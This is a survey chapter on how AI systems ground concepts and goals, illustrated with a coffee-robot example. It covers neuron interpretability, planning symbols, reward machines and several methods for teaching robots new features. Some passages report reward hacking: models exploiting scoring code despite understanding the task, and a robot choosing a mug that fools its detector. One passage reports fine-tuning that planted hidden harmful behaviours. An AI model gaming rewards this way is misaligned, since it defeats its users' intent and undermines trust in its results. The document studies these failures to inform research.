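The evidence so far compares whole representations, but interpretability researchers have also looked for concepts inside individual neurons. A neuron in a language model computes one number from its input, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the model's running state. For years most researchers thought neurons were a poor place to look because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

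In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped to establish the older view, examined neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B and counted positive and negative activations separately. By this estimate, about 90% have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be extensions of one idea. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself" during training. The cat and car neuron was similarly responding to a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

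*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examined what neurons contribute to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

This makes it more plausible that a model's concepts are ones people can recognise and name. But a neuron can be described in human words without following a human concept. The John neuron, for example, has a single clear effect, yet people don't sort the world into things named John and everything else. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing". For example, a researcher who sees the V shape will count one job where someone else counts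 two.

The size of a network also affects its concepts. Cammarata trained versions of one image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. So even if every neuron has a clear meaning, that meaning may be broader or narrower than the person's concept, as in the earlier problem with "laptop" and "electronics".

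*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, tested written descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, a judge could distinguish passages that made it fire from random text with 95% accuracy. That is impressive, but the test doesn't check whether the description captures the concept's boundaries. "Responds to electronics" would score well both for a neuron that tracks circuits and for one that tracks things liquid would ruin, because random text rarely includes cases where the two differ. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons mix unrelated things.

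Some researchers are sceptical. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of one) to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if every neuron is readable, there would be many to read for each token. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure directly.

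### Having the concept and pursuing the goal

Even if the evidence were as favourable as possible and the coffee robot had exactly its owner's concept of dry electronics, it would presumably also have a concept of her believing that her electronics are dry, since that helps predict what she will do. While she can see the whole desk, her belief matches the facts, so her approval is consistent with either concept as the goal. Both concepts are natural enough for people to have them, so the natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't favour the one she meant.

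The main objection to relying on shared concepts is that a model can understand what people mean and still not act on it. Existing systems give this some support. The reward-hacking models METR studied seemed to know what users meant by a task and exploited the scoring code anyway. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that when further training gave models hidden or harmful behaviours, it reused functions that neurons already had, which suggests that a model doesn't need new concepts to start behaving badly.

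Agreement on familiar cases may not extend to unusual ones. Nearly all the evidence above concerns familiar objects and ordinary text, and even there agreement is uneven. Studdiford and colleagues found that models matched people better on concrete objects and typical members of a category, and worse on words with several meanings. A machine that pursues a goal also chooses the plans it rates highest, which makes it more likely to choose plans it overrates. Suppose the robot's concept of safety matches its owner's for 99% of possible plans, and the other 1% are bad plans that it rates too highly. If it draws 100 plans at random and picks the one with the best rating, there is a 63% chance that the draw includes at least one of the bad plans, and those are the most likely to be picked. A stronger planner that considers 1,000 plans is almost certain to find one.

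Shared concepts can reduce how much a person has to explain. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave vision models a single labelled example of each category and asked them to classify new images. The human-aligned versions did better in 32 of 40 comparisons. A model that groups lizards with other animals can learn more about "animal" from one picture of a lizard than one that groups them with fruit. A robot with such a representation might need to be told about only one laptop to keep coffee away from phones as well, though someone would probably still have to tell it about the mug.

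## How are the symbols in a plan tied to what a machine perceives?

A household robot that plans its own work may receive its goal as a formula, such as on(cup, coaster). A person reading the formula thinks of a cup, but the planning program has only a string of characters. Separate software must therefore decide from the pixels of a camera image whether the formula is true.

The classic statement of this difficulty is Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every entry explains unfamiliar characters with more unfamiliar characters. A person who already speaks another language might manage it, as cryptologists sometimes do with ancient languages. Harnad thinks it would be impossible for someone with no first language, and a program that handles symbols purely by their shape is in the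 same position as that person.

The standard reply was that symbols get their meaning when someone connects them to the world in the right way. Harnad answers that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem. He proposes learned detectors, perhaps neural networks, for the features that distinguish a horse from a mule or a donkey. The name of each category becomes an elementary symbol, and other symbols get their meaning from combinations of these. Many robots now work roughly like this. Harnad says a detector only has to separate the members of a category from things one might confuse with them, so how well it works depends on what it is likely to encounter. For example, a detector for things that liquid will ruin can work well until the owner buys a heated mug, which it might mistake for an ordinary one.

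### A small plan

Many planning programs use models written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A state is a list of the predicates that are true, and anything missing from the list counts as false. An action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the predicates it makes true or false. Two actions are enough for an example:

- pick-up(x, y) requires on(x, y) and hand-empty. It makes holding(x) and free(y) true, and on(x, y) and hand-empty false.
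- put-down(x, y) requires holding(x) and free(y). It makes on(x, y) and hand-empty true, and holding(x) and free(y) false.

The goal is on(cup, coaster), but a phone is lying on the coaster.

| Step | What is true afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | on(cup, tray), on(phone, coaster), free(desk), hand-empty |
| pick-up(phone, coaster) | on(cup, tray), holding(phone), free(coaster), free(desk) |
| put-down(phone, desk) | on(cup, tray), on(phone, desk), free(coaster), hand-empty |
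| pick-up(cup, tray) | holding(cup), on(phone, desk), free(coaster), free(tray) |
| put-down(cup, coaster) | on(cup, coaster), on(phone, desk), free(tray), hand-empty |

The planner finds these steps by search. It has to move the phone first, because putting the cup on the coaster requires free(coaster). If we replaced "on" with "xq" throughout the model, the planner would return the same plan.

Now suppose the phone is as black as the coaster, and the image software misses the phone and marks the coaster as free. Given that input, the planner correctly finds that the shortest plan is to pick up the cup and put it on the coaster, so the robot sets the hot coffee on the phone.

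### Symbols that come from skills

Engineers have usually chosen a robot's symbols by intuition. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) found in *From Skills to Symbols* that a robot's skills determine which symbols it needs for planning. A skill is a control program, such as one that opens a cupboard. A symbol is a name together with a test that the robot can run on any state, so each symbol represents the set of states that pass the test.

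Suppose the robot is somewhere in a set of states Z and plans to use skill 1 and then skill 2. Let I₁ and I₂ be the sets of states in which each skill can start, and let Z₁ contain every state in which skill 1 might end. The plan is certain to be executable exactly when

Z ⊆ I₁ and Z₁ ⊆ I₂

A longer plan adds one such condition for each skill. A robot can therefore check any plan if it has symbols for where its skills can start and can work out where they lead. It cannot manage with less, because any correct check has to test the same conditions. (A second version of the theory replaces sets with probability distributions, for skills that sometimes fail.)

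Konidaris and colleagues tried this on a two-armed robot in a room with a cupboard, a cooler, a bottle and a light switch. The robot couldn't open either container while holding the bottle. A light in the cupboard blinded the robot's sensors when it was on, and the open cupboard door blocked the switch. From 167 recorded uses of the robot's skills, the software derived a set of symbols and 12 action descriptions. It then took five milliseconds to plan how to move the bottle from the cooler to the cupboard. The robot opened the cooler, went to the cupboard, turned off the light, opened the cupboard, and then went back for the bottle.

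The symbols had names like symbol11, and the researchers had to generate pictures of the matching states to see that symbol11 meant "no object in the cooler". No symbol stood for the bottle being in the cupboard. The bottle could only be in the cooler, the gripper or the cupboard, so the researchers stated the goal as an empty cooler and stowed arms, with both containers closed and the light off. If someone had taken the bottle away, the robot could have achieved this goal without putting the bottle in the cupboard.

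The symbols a robot needs to work out what it can do may therefore not include those a person needs to state a goal. The coffee robot can carry a cup over a laptop as easily as over bare wood, and a wet laptop doesn't prevent any of its skills from starting. By the criterion of Konidaris and colleagues, the robot needs no symbol for a cup being over a laptop or for a laptop being wet.

The symbols also depend on which skills the robot has. In the same room, a robot that drives to the middle of each wall needs a symbol for being at the left wall, while one that follows walls until they end needs a symbol for the lower left corner. Konidaris (2015) points out in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* that adding new skills must result in a new representation. If a robot keeps learning skills, a goal stated in its old symbols may need translating, much as in de Blanc's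 corridor.

The theory treats a person's goal as one more skill, which can start only when the goal is true. This gives the goal a symbol, but somebody has to supply the test for whether the goal is true. Another approach starts with the person's symbols. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) takes predicates such as Grasped(robot, stick) as given and learns skills that make them true. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) instead learns both the symbols and the skills from raw demonstrations.

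### Inventing predicates

Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025) note in *SkillWrapper* that non-experts couldn't read the symbols that earlier methods learned, and often had to inspect the states that triggered them. Their system, also called SkillWrapper, starts with a set of skills but no predicates, and uses GPT-5 to invent predicates with English names.

1. The robot tries out sequences of skills. It records an image before and after each attempt, and whether the attempt succeeded.
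2. The software looks for a success and a failure of the same skill that its current model can't tell apart.
3. GPT-5 receives this pair and proposes a predicate that might explain the difference.
4. GPT-5 judges whether the new predicate is true in the recorded images. The software keeps the predicate if it makes the model fit the whole record well enough.
5. The software groups successful attempts by what they changed. The preconditions of an action are the predicates that were true at the start of every attempt in its group.

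Suppose the coffee robot's model has holding(cup) as the only precondition for putting the cup on the coaster. The robot succeeds the first time but fails the second because a phone is in the way. The model predicted success both times, so GPT-5 is given the images from both attempts and might propose the predicate free(coaster).

Yang and colleagues tested SkillWrapper in a simulated kitchen with six objects and five skills. They used 20 easy problems with solutions of up to 7 steps, 20 hard ones of up to 15 steps, and 10 impossible ones, for which the right answer is that no plan exists.

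| Method | Easy solved | Hard solved | Impossible recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model written by an expert | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| Simulator's built-in predicates | 79% | 22% | 42% |
| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper with random exploration | 4% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 proposes predicates from all images at once | 23% | 2% | 63% |
| A foundation model picks each action directly | 46% | 14% | 20% |

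SkillWrapper came close to the expert's model on easy problems but not on hard ones, where it tried 6.3 plans per problem on average. Random exploration's perfect score in the last column is misleading, because its models almost never found a plan for any problem. The method with built-in predicates solved fewer hard problems than SkillWrapper, even though its predicates describe every simulated state completely and it had access to the true state. This fits the view that which predicates are useful depends on the skills, though the method's results varied a lot between runs. On a real robot arm, SkillWrapper recognised only two-thirds of the impossible problems, and the expert's model recognised just under half. Misread images were a common cause of failure.

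An English name makes a predicate easier to discuss, but GPT-5 determines from an image whether the predicate is true. If GPT-5 classifies a coaster under a newspaper as free and the owner wouldn't, the owner can't tell that from the name. SkillWrapper also invents predicates only to explain why skills succeed or fail, so its coffee robot would get a predicate for wet laptops only if a wet laptop affected whether some skill counted as a success.

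In *ExoPredicator* (2025), a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, examines a recorded run, proposes concepts and turns them into code. The software then keeps the subset that lets a planner use little computation to find plans similar to successful demonstrations. It might keep "near the laptop" if the demonstrations go around laptops.

In *SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026), people choose the predicates and a vision-language model only decides which ones are true. The model first lists the objects in an image, then fills in each predicate by choosing from that list. This prevents it from calling the same object "red block" in one predicate and "red square" in another, but an object it leaves off the list can't appear in any predicate. The planner needs no preconditions or effects for actions, because it gets the result of each action from a simulator and favours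 states in which more of the goal is true. The system achieved state-of-the-art results on two benchmarks, one for reading scenes and one for planning.

*Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* (2025) compared asking vision-language models for a plan directly with five ways of having them write a planning problem for a separate planner. Writing the problem worked better, but the models still left out too much. Small error rates also add up across a scene. If a scene has 20 facts and a model judges each correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, it gets the whole scene right only 67% of the time.

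### Can people state goals in predicates?

Even with accurate tests, people have to write down the right combination of predicates. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) compared this with writing a reward function. Participants watched a video of a robot carrying out a task, such as moving a suitcase, and specified an objective that would produce the same behaviour. For a goal, they chose the facts that should be true at the end. For a reward function, they filled in a table of points, such as 50 points for ending the task with the robot holding the suitcase. A separate group received a finished goal or reward function and picked the video that matched it.

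| Study | People | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying, main study | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Specifying, with videos that highlighted changing facts | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Specifying, one task, with points for facts only | 15 | 67% | 67% |
| Predicting behaviour | 15 | 93% | 91% |

In the main study, 87% of participants found goals easier to specify than reward functions, which took 81% longer to write on average. Rani and colleagues conclude that non-experts are equally capable with both methods. This fits the follow-up studies and the prediction task, but in the main study participants wrote correct reward functions much more often than correct goals. The scoring explains part of the gap. A reward function could count as correct even if it made other behaviour equally good, while a goal that left out a necessary fact counted as wrong. (By the paper's formal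 definition, even a table of zeros is correct, because it makes every behaviour optimal.) If reward functions that made other behaviour equally good are excluded, the share counted as correct falls from 47% to 38%.

The tasks were also small, with six or seven facts, all listed on the screen. The study therefore didn't test whether people would think of the right facts themselves, or whether they and the robot would agree on when a fact is true.

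The most common mistake participants made with goals was to include facts that were true only partway through the task. For example, someone might include "the robot is holding the suitcase" even though the robot puts it down at the end, which makes the goal impossible to achieve. These participants were describing the steps of the task, which a reward function can accommodate because the robot can earn points for picking up the suitcase and still put it down later.

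### Reward machines

A reward machine lets people specify a procedure directly. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018, and Rani and colleagues suggest including it in future comparisons. It is a small automaton with a number of stages. It moves from one stage to another when certain predicates become true, and some of the moves earn a reward. One for the coffee robot could look like this:

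| Current stage | Predicate that becomes true | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | filled(cup) | Carrying | 0 |
| Carrying | over(cup, laptop) | Failed | 0 |
| Carrying | at(cup, owner) | Done | 1 |

Bringing the cup to the owner earns a point in the Carrying stage but nothing in the Waiting stage, so the robot gets no reward for bringing an empty cup. The machine also records whether the coffee passed over the laptop, which a goal about the final state would leave out. The robot learns by trial and error as usual, with the current stage as an extra input.

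Errors in the predicate detectors can have lasting effects because this machine never returns to an earlier stage. If the detector for filled(cup) gives a false positive on 1% of images of an empty cup, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in 200 images (20 seconds of video at ten images a second) is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The machine then moves to Carrying, and the robot can earn its point by delivering an empty cup. If the detector for over(cup, laptop) misses the laptop, the robot gets full reward for carrying coffee over it.

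Learning can make these errors more frequent. If a mug's dark lining falsely triggers the detector, a robot trained to maximise reward may learn to choose that mug, because doing so earns the point faster than waiting for coffee.

One remedy is for the robot to keep a probability for each stage instead of committing to a single stage. It then has to combine the evidence from different images correctly. Suppose the detector gives a 10% probability that a cup is full in each of 20 images of the same motionless cup. If the robot treats the images as independent, it calculates a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, that the cup was full in at least one of them. But every image shows the same cup, so the answer should still be about 10%. A model trained on whole sequences of images can learn to account for this dependence, but someone has to label the stages in those sequences, which means deciding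 how much coffee makes a cup count as full.

### Should machines communicate in symbols?

In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021), Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues argue that AI systems should be able to take advice and explain themselves in symbols, whatever representations they use internally. The symbols must be ones people already understand, so those that a robot derives from its own skills may not be suitable. Without a shared vocabulary, people would have to learn the machine's representation, or people and machines would have to exchange raw data such as videos and motion paths.

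Communicating through raw data often takes a lot of work. The owner can say "keep the coffee away from the electronics" in a few seconds, but she might have to compare many pairs of paths to convey the same rule. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that other kinds of communication suit tasks that are hard to put into words, such as gripping a cup, and want symbols to supplement them. The machine's internal representation needn't be symbolic. In EXPAND, a system they also describe, a person names the objects that matter for a decision, and an object detector turns the names into image regions for a network that learns from pixels.

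Even when a person and a machine use the same symbols, the detectors that link those symbols to data may not match what the person means. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that this link will always be noisy, and think it should follow the user's own understanding of each concept. For everyday words, they consider labels from crowdworkers completely sufficient. This seems too optimistic for goals, because people who agree that laptops and phones are electronics may still disagree about whether a heated mug is.

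An explanation in shared symbols only approximates what a non-symbolic system computes. If the system's decision depended on something that has no symbol, the explanation may leave it out, and a clear explanation could make a user more confident than she should be.

Part of the proposal is now routine because language models let people give instructions in ordinary words, without anyone first building a vocabulary and a detector for each item. But developers then have no separate test for "electronics" to inspect. Rani and colleagues point out that a language model would still have to translate the user's words into a goal or reward function, and that the words may not contain enough information for this.

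A fixed vocabulary will also usually be incomplete. Kambhampati and colleagues warn that a system may interpret a person's input using only the concepts it has, without detecting that it needs a new one. The coffee robot did this when it attributed its owner's detours to the bowl. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a system should always keep some uncertainty about its interpretation, though this didn't protect the laptop in the coffee robot example. In their work on symbolic explanations of plans, a system can detect a gap when it finds no explanation in its vocabulary. It then needs a person to supply the missing concept, as in a later system called PRESCA.

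## How can a person teach a machine a concept it lacks?

Before anyone can teach the coffee robot about laptops, somebody has to notice that it lacks the concept. Its owner can't see its list of features, only that it carries the cup over her laptop again after she has pushed the arm aside. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) describes a method, FERL, that lets a robot detect the gap itself. The robot checks whether its existing features can explain each correction and, if they can't, asks the person to teach it a new feature.

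### Noticing the gap

The check reuses β, which in the Boltzmann model of choice measures how reliably a person picks the better option. Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues (2020) had the robot infer it along with the weights of its features. If a person seems careless under every possible weighting, she may well care about something the robot doesn't measure. A coffee robot that can explain its owner's detours only as random choices would treat that as a sign that it may be missing a feature.

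When the person gives a demonstration, the robot updates a joint belief about the weights and β. It raises the alarm if the most probable β is below a threshold ε for every weighting. (The weights need a fixed overall size, because doubling them all and halving β gives the same predictions.) In one example, a person guided a real arm to keep a cup close to the table, and the robot had a feature for the cup's distance from the table. The robot inferred the right weights, but its estimate of β was somewhat lower than the one it got from a flawless simulated demonstration.

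A push in the middle of a delivery needs a faster calculation. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, the longer version of the FERL paper, use

β̂ ∝ 1 / (‖a_H‖² − ‖a_H*‖²)

Here a_H is the person's push, and a_H* is the most efficient push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amounts. The robot updates its weights as usual if β̂ is at least ε, and otherwise asks for a lesson.

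Suppose the owner pushes the arm sideways with a strength of 10, and the path gets 0.4 metres longer. The robot's features capture only the longer path, and a push of 4 in a better direction would have lengthened it just as much. The difference between the squared strengths is 100 − 16 = 84, so the confidence is about 0.012 (taking the constant as 1). Another time, she pushes with a strength of 10 to straighten the cup, where 9.5 would have been enough. The difference is then 9.75, and the confidence is about 0.10. With a threshold of 0.05, the robot asks for a lesson after the sideways push and adjusts its weights after the push that straightens the cup.

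This test detects input that the robot's features can't explain, which isn't quite the same as detecting a missing concept. If the robot has a feature for the bowl, and the bowl stands beside the laptop, then a push away from the laptop is also an efficient push away from the bowl. The robot's confidence is then high, and it attributes the push to the bowl, as before. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise in what the person does, and they expect this to happen more often as the set of rewards the robot can express grows. They propose collecting a lot more input, since each push may fit some reward but eventually no reward will fit them all. A clumsy push can also make the test indicate a missing feature when nothing is missing.

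### Feature traces

Earlier robots that detected a missing feature could only ignore the correction or stop working. With FERL, the person instead provides feature traces, which are movements of the robot's arm along which the feature should never increase. To give one, the owner holds the arm directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and then moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance.

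She could give ordinary demonstrations, but these mix up what matters with how much it matters. After one detour, the robot might infer that she likes curved paths. She could also rate states with numbers, but people are unreliable at that and the robot would need a great many ratings. In a trace, she only has to get the order right, and every pair of states becomes a training example. The traces in the experiments had 31 states on average, which makes 465 ordered pairs per trace, or 4,650 for ten traces. These provide much less information than 4,650 separate judgements because all the pairs in a trace come from the same path, so she has to vary the traces' directions and heights.

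The new feature φ is a small neural network, and its training minimises L_ord + λL_equiv, where λ sets the balance between two terms:

L_ord = −Σ log [ e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′)) ]

L_equiv = −Σ log [ e^(φ(s) + φ(s′)) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))² ]

L_ord sums over the ordered pairs, with s earlier in the trace than s′. A pair adds 0.13 if φ(s) is 2 higher than φ(s′), and 2.13 if it is 2 lower. This term favors values that fall along each trace, but it would allow one trace to go from 9 to 7 and another from 3 to 1. L_equiv therefore sums over pairs of starting states and pairs of end states from different traces, and is smallest when the two values in each pair are equal. A teacher who can't start where the feature is strongest can say that a trace starts at, for example, 30% of the feature's range.

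The robot adds the finished feature to its list with a weight of zero. Then it returns to the push it couldn't explain and applies the standard learning rule given earlier, changing only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. Suppose the push reduced closeness to the laptop from 0.6 to 0, and the step size α is 3. The weight of closeness rises from 0 to 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The direct route now has a cost of 1.0 + 1.8 × 0.6 = 2.08 and the detour 1.4, so the robot takes the detour.

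### How well it worked

Bobu and colleagues first had someone who knew the algorithm teach six features to a real robot arm with seven joints. They compared each learned feature with the intended one at 10,000 positions the arm could reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough to teach height above the table and closeness to the laptop well. A feature that discouraged passing over or between two objects needed more traces, and ten captured only its general shape.

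The inputs were 27 coordinates for the joints and objects and nine numbers for the hand's orientation. Training on all 36 at once was surprisingly difficult, because the network picked up accidental correlations between them. Each feature therefore used either the coordinates or the orientation. The paper leaves larger inputs, such as camera images with thousands of numbers, to future work.

The next experiments tested whether the features led to better rewards. In each of three tasks, the arm had two features and lacked a third that mattered. The comparison method, a form of deep inverse reinforcement learning, also had the two known features, but it had to learn the rest of the reward from up to ten full demonstrations. FERL's rewards were closer to the intended ones with any amount of data. They also improved steadily with more traces, while the other method's rewards didn't improve consistently.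 When the robot started with no features, the other method did about as well as FERL if the reward depended only on height above the table, but did worse if it depended on two or three features.

Novices did less well. Because of the pandemic, the 12 participants taught a simulated arm by dragging it with a mouse, which several found frustrating. Each gave ten traces for each of three features. Their results were much closer to the expert's than to an untrained network's, and didn't differ significantly from the expert's (p = 0.096), though a sample of 12 is too small to rule out a real difference. When only one feature was missing, rewards built on novices' features still beat the comparison method, even though that method had expert demonstrations on the real arm. When all the features came from novices, the advantage disappeared. Using a mouse may partly explain this, but errors adding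 up across several rough features would have the same effect.

Traces also can't teach a concept that depends on information missing from the inputs. The arm's inputs included the coordinates of a laptop and a person but not those of a phone, so no set of traces could have taught it to avoid phones.

### Finding examples through their consequences

Some concepts are simply true or false, such as being in a room, so moving an arm from "more" to "less" makes little sense for them. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) presents PRESCA, a system built for such concepts. PRESCA keeps a vocabulary of predicates, each with a classifier that recognises it in an image, and lets users add new ones.

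The test is a small game based on Minecraft, played on a seven-by-seven grid. An agent has to drop a ladder at a target. It can either collect planks and build a ladder at a crafting station, or enter a storage area, pick up a broken ladder and repair it at the station. The user wants the agent to stay out of the storage area, but the vocabulary has no predicate for being there, although it does have one for having a broken ladder, has_broken_ladder.

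1. The user names the new concept, in_storage_area, and says how it relates to a known one. Here, the agent must be in the storage area to pick up the broken ladder.
2. The agent moves at random until has_broken_ladder changes from false to true. It must have been in the storage area just before, so that state becomes an example. PRESCA collects 40 of these.
3. The agent takes short random walks from the examples, since nearby states are probably in the storage area too. The user labels the states until there are 100 positive ones.
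4. The user labels randomly chosen states until there are 200 negative ones. This goes quickly because most states are outside the storage area.
5. PRESCA trains a classifier on the labelled images and adds it to the vocabulary, where later users can use it.
6. The agent learns the task again, with a penalty of 2 for every visit to a state that the classifier places in the storage area.

Random sampling alone would have made step 3 slow. If one state in fifty were in the storage area, the user would have to label about 5,000 states to find 100 positive ones.

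The known concept may be further down the causal chain. If PRESCA starts with only has_ladder, it first has to learn has_broken_ladder. A new ladder doesn't guarantee that there was a broken one, since the agent may have made it from planks. To save labelling effort, the user draws a box around the relevant part of each of 15 images. PRESCA then searches a large set of unlabelled images for similar patches and labels those images itself. The resulting classifier is rough, but it only has to help find enough examples of the next concept. If it fails too often, PRESCA goes back to requesting labels from the user.

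| Concept known at the start | Links in the chain | Labels | Boxes | Labels without the box method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the broken ladder | 1 | 303 | none | not applicable |
| Has a ladder | 2 | 381 | 15 | 527 |
| Ladder is at the target | 3 | 382 | 30 | 689 |

In every version, the agent delivered the ladder on all ten maps and stayed out of the storage area. An agent trained on the original reward also delivered it every time, but always went through the storage area.

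That contrast is less impressive than it sounds, because Soni and colleagues designed the original reward to produce it. The agent earned 1 point for delivering the ladder and 2 more for picking up the broken one, so the route through the storage area was worth 3 points and the other route 1, minus a tiny penalty per step. This was a fair way to check that PRESCA was the reason an agent followed the preference, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary agent would ignore such a preference.

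The penalty worked because the agent has to enter the storage area and then pick up the ladder. It is therefore penalized at least twice and loses 4 points, which leaves the forbidden route with a score of −1. If the classifier had missed one of those two states, the routes would have scored about the same.

The researchers set quotas of 100 positive and 200 negative examples, which account for nearly all of the 303 labels. The total therefore shows that PRESCA wasted few questions, but not that a classifier needs 300 answers. The user was a program that answered every question and drew every box correctly. The paper argues that comparing whole behaviours would take more feedback, but it didn't test this.

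Step 2 has a drawback that the table leaves out. The agent must enter the storage area dozens of times to learn that it shouldn't. This is harmless in a game, but the equivalent for the coffee robot is getting a laptop wet. The robot's owner would have to use a simulator or find a harmless event that also happens only near electronics.

### Which two are more alike?

Traces and PRESCA both require the person to single out one concept, and she may not be able to list the things she cares about. In *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), she sees three paths and picks the two that are most alike, much like answering the odd-one-out questions in the THINGS data. Suppose one path passes far to the left of the laptop, one far to the right, and one straight over it. The middle path is closer in shape to each outer path than the outer paths are to each other. She would still pair the outer two,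 because both keep her laptop dry.

A network turns each path into a short vector. If she pairs paths A and B and rejects C, training reduces

max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0) + max(d(A, B) − d(B, C) + α, 0)

where d is the squared distance between two vectors and α is a safety margin (not the step size above). The loss is zero once A and B are closer to each other than either is to C by at least the margin. The robot then learns a reward from her preferences, using these vectors in place of raw data.

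In a test that used simulated answers about a robot arm, vectors learned from 100 questions were no more useful than those of an untrained network, but vectors learned from 1,000 questions were more useful than those of every alternative tested. Networks that had learned their vectors from people's preferences often did worse than untrained ones. Bobu and colleagues suspect that these networks had learned features that were only correlated with the preferred behaviour, as the coffee robot did with the bowl.

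Ten people then answered 100 questions each, and the researchers trained one network on all the answers. The network was about twice as good as an untrained one at recovering the two features in the task. It also predicted preferences significantly better, though the benefit was much smaller than in simulation. It worked about as well for a person whose answers had been left out of the training, so one group's answers can help someone else.

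Some participants struggled when one path was better on height and another on distance from the laptop. The researchers had also told everyone about the two features beforehand and admit that they "almost 'engineered'" the participants' representation. The study therefore doesn't show whether similarity questions can uncover concepts that nobody has mentioned. The vectors also have no names, so the owner still couldn't use them to say "keep away from the electronics".

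### A little softer, please

People can often say how a behaviour should change even when they can't define what they want. In *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022), a user watches a robot walk and asks for softer or smaller steps. Beforehand, the developers rank clips by each attribute, and a network learns to score the attribute's strength in any clip. A second network learns a reward for behaviour that matches a given set of target scores. The user never sees the scores. Each time the user says "more" or "less", the range that must contain the right score narrows, and the robot tries the middle of that range.

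This method needs very few answers from the person. If an attribute has ten distinguishable levels, repeatedly halving the range finds the right one in three or four steps. Across four simulated tasks, the method reached the target in 80–100% of trials, and successful trials took between 2.5 and 6.4 corrections on average. Learning from comparisons between pairs of clips took between 85 and 162 answers where it worked, and it almost never worked for a simulated snake. These counts exclude the developers' work of labelling about 200 clips for two attributes. The method failed more often when the target was near an extreme, such as very soft steps.

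The nine attributes were fairly narrow, such as softness, speed and the sharpness of a car's steering. The concept in a request like "be more cautious" would be harder to teach. Someone ranking clips by caution would have to decide whether a slow delivery close to the laptop is more cautious than a quick one far from it. If the owner would rank the clips differently from the developers, her request would change the robot's behavior in a way she didn't intend.

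### When a known feature matters

Sometimes the robot has the right feature but doesn't account for when it matters, as with the owner who minds only full cups beside her laptop. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) pass each feature through a small network that also receives the rest of the state and outputs a calibrated feature. For example, a closeness to the laptop of 0.6 might stay at 0.6 when the cup is full and drop to 0 when it is empty. If the calibrated feature has a weight of −2, the robot loses 1.2 points for passing the laptop with a full cup and nothing for passing it with an empty one.

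To teach it, the owner compares two states and says which one better respects a single feature, such as distance from the laptop, or says that they are equally good. "Equally good" is an important answer because it shows where the context makes no difference. She doesn't have to say that the cup's fullness matters. The network has to learn that from her answers.

In simulation, rewards built on calibrated features were up to 15% more accurate after five or ten questions about preferences than rewards built on the best alternative. Both methods had used the same number of questions beforehand. But the networks didn't fully learn that a feature stops mattering when the stove is off or the cup is empty, so the coffee robot might still make some unnecessary detours with an empty cup.

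Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also ran an in-person study with 12 people, who taught a simulated robot how far to keep a utensil from a person and from a stove, depending on the utensil's sharpness and the stove's heat. Participants rated the calibrated features as closer to what they wanted than the original ones after only 25 answers. Ratings rose further with 50 answers and then levelled off. Participants' preferences varied a lot. For distance from a person, six wanted roughly the same thing, while the other six described five different variations.

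### What the lessons cost

| Method | What the person does | Amount | Who taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature traces | Moves the arm from "more" to "less" | About 10 traces per feature | One expert, then 12 novices in a simulator |
| PRESCA | Labels images and draws boxes | 303–382 labels, up to 30 boxes | A program |
| Similarity questions | Picks the two paths most alike | 1,000 answers for two features | 10 people |
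| Relative attributes | Ranks clips, then asks for more or less | About 200 clips for two attributes, then a few corrections | Targets and scores computed by a program |
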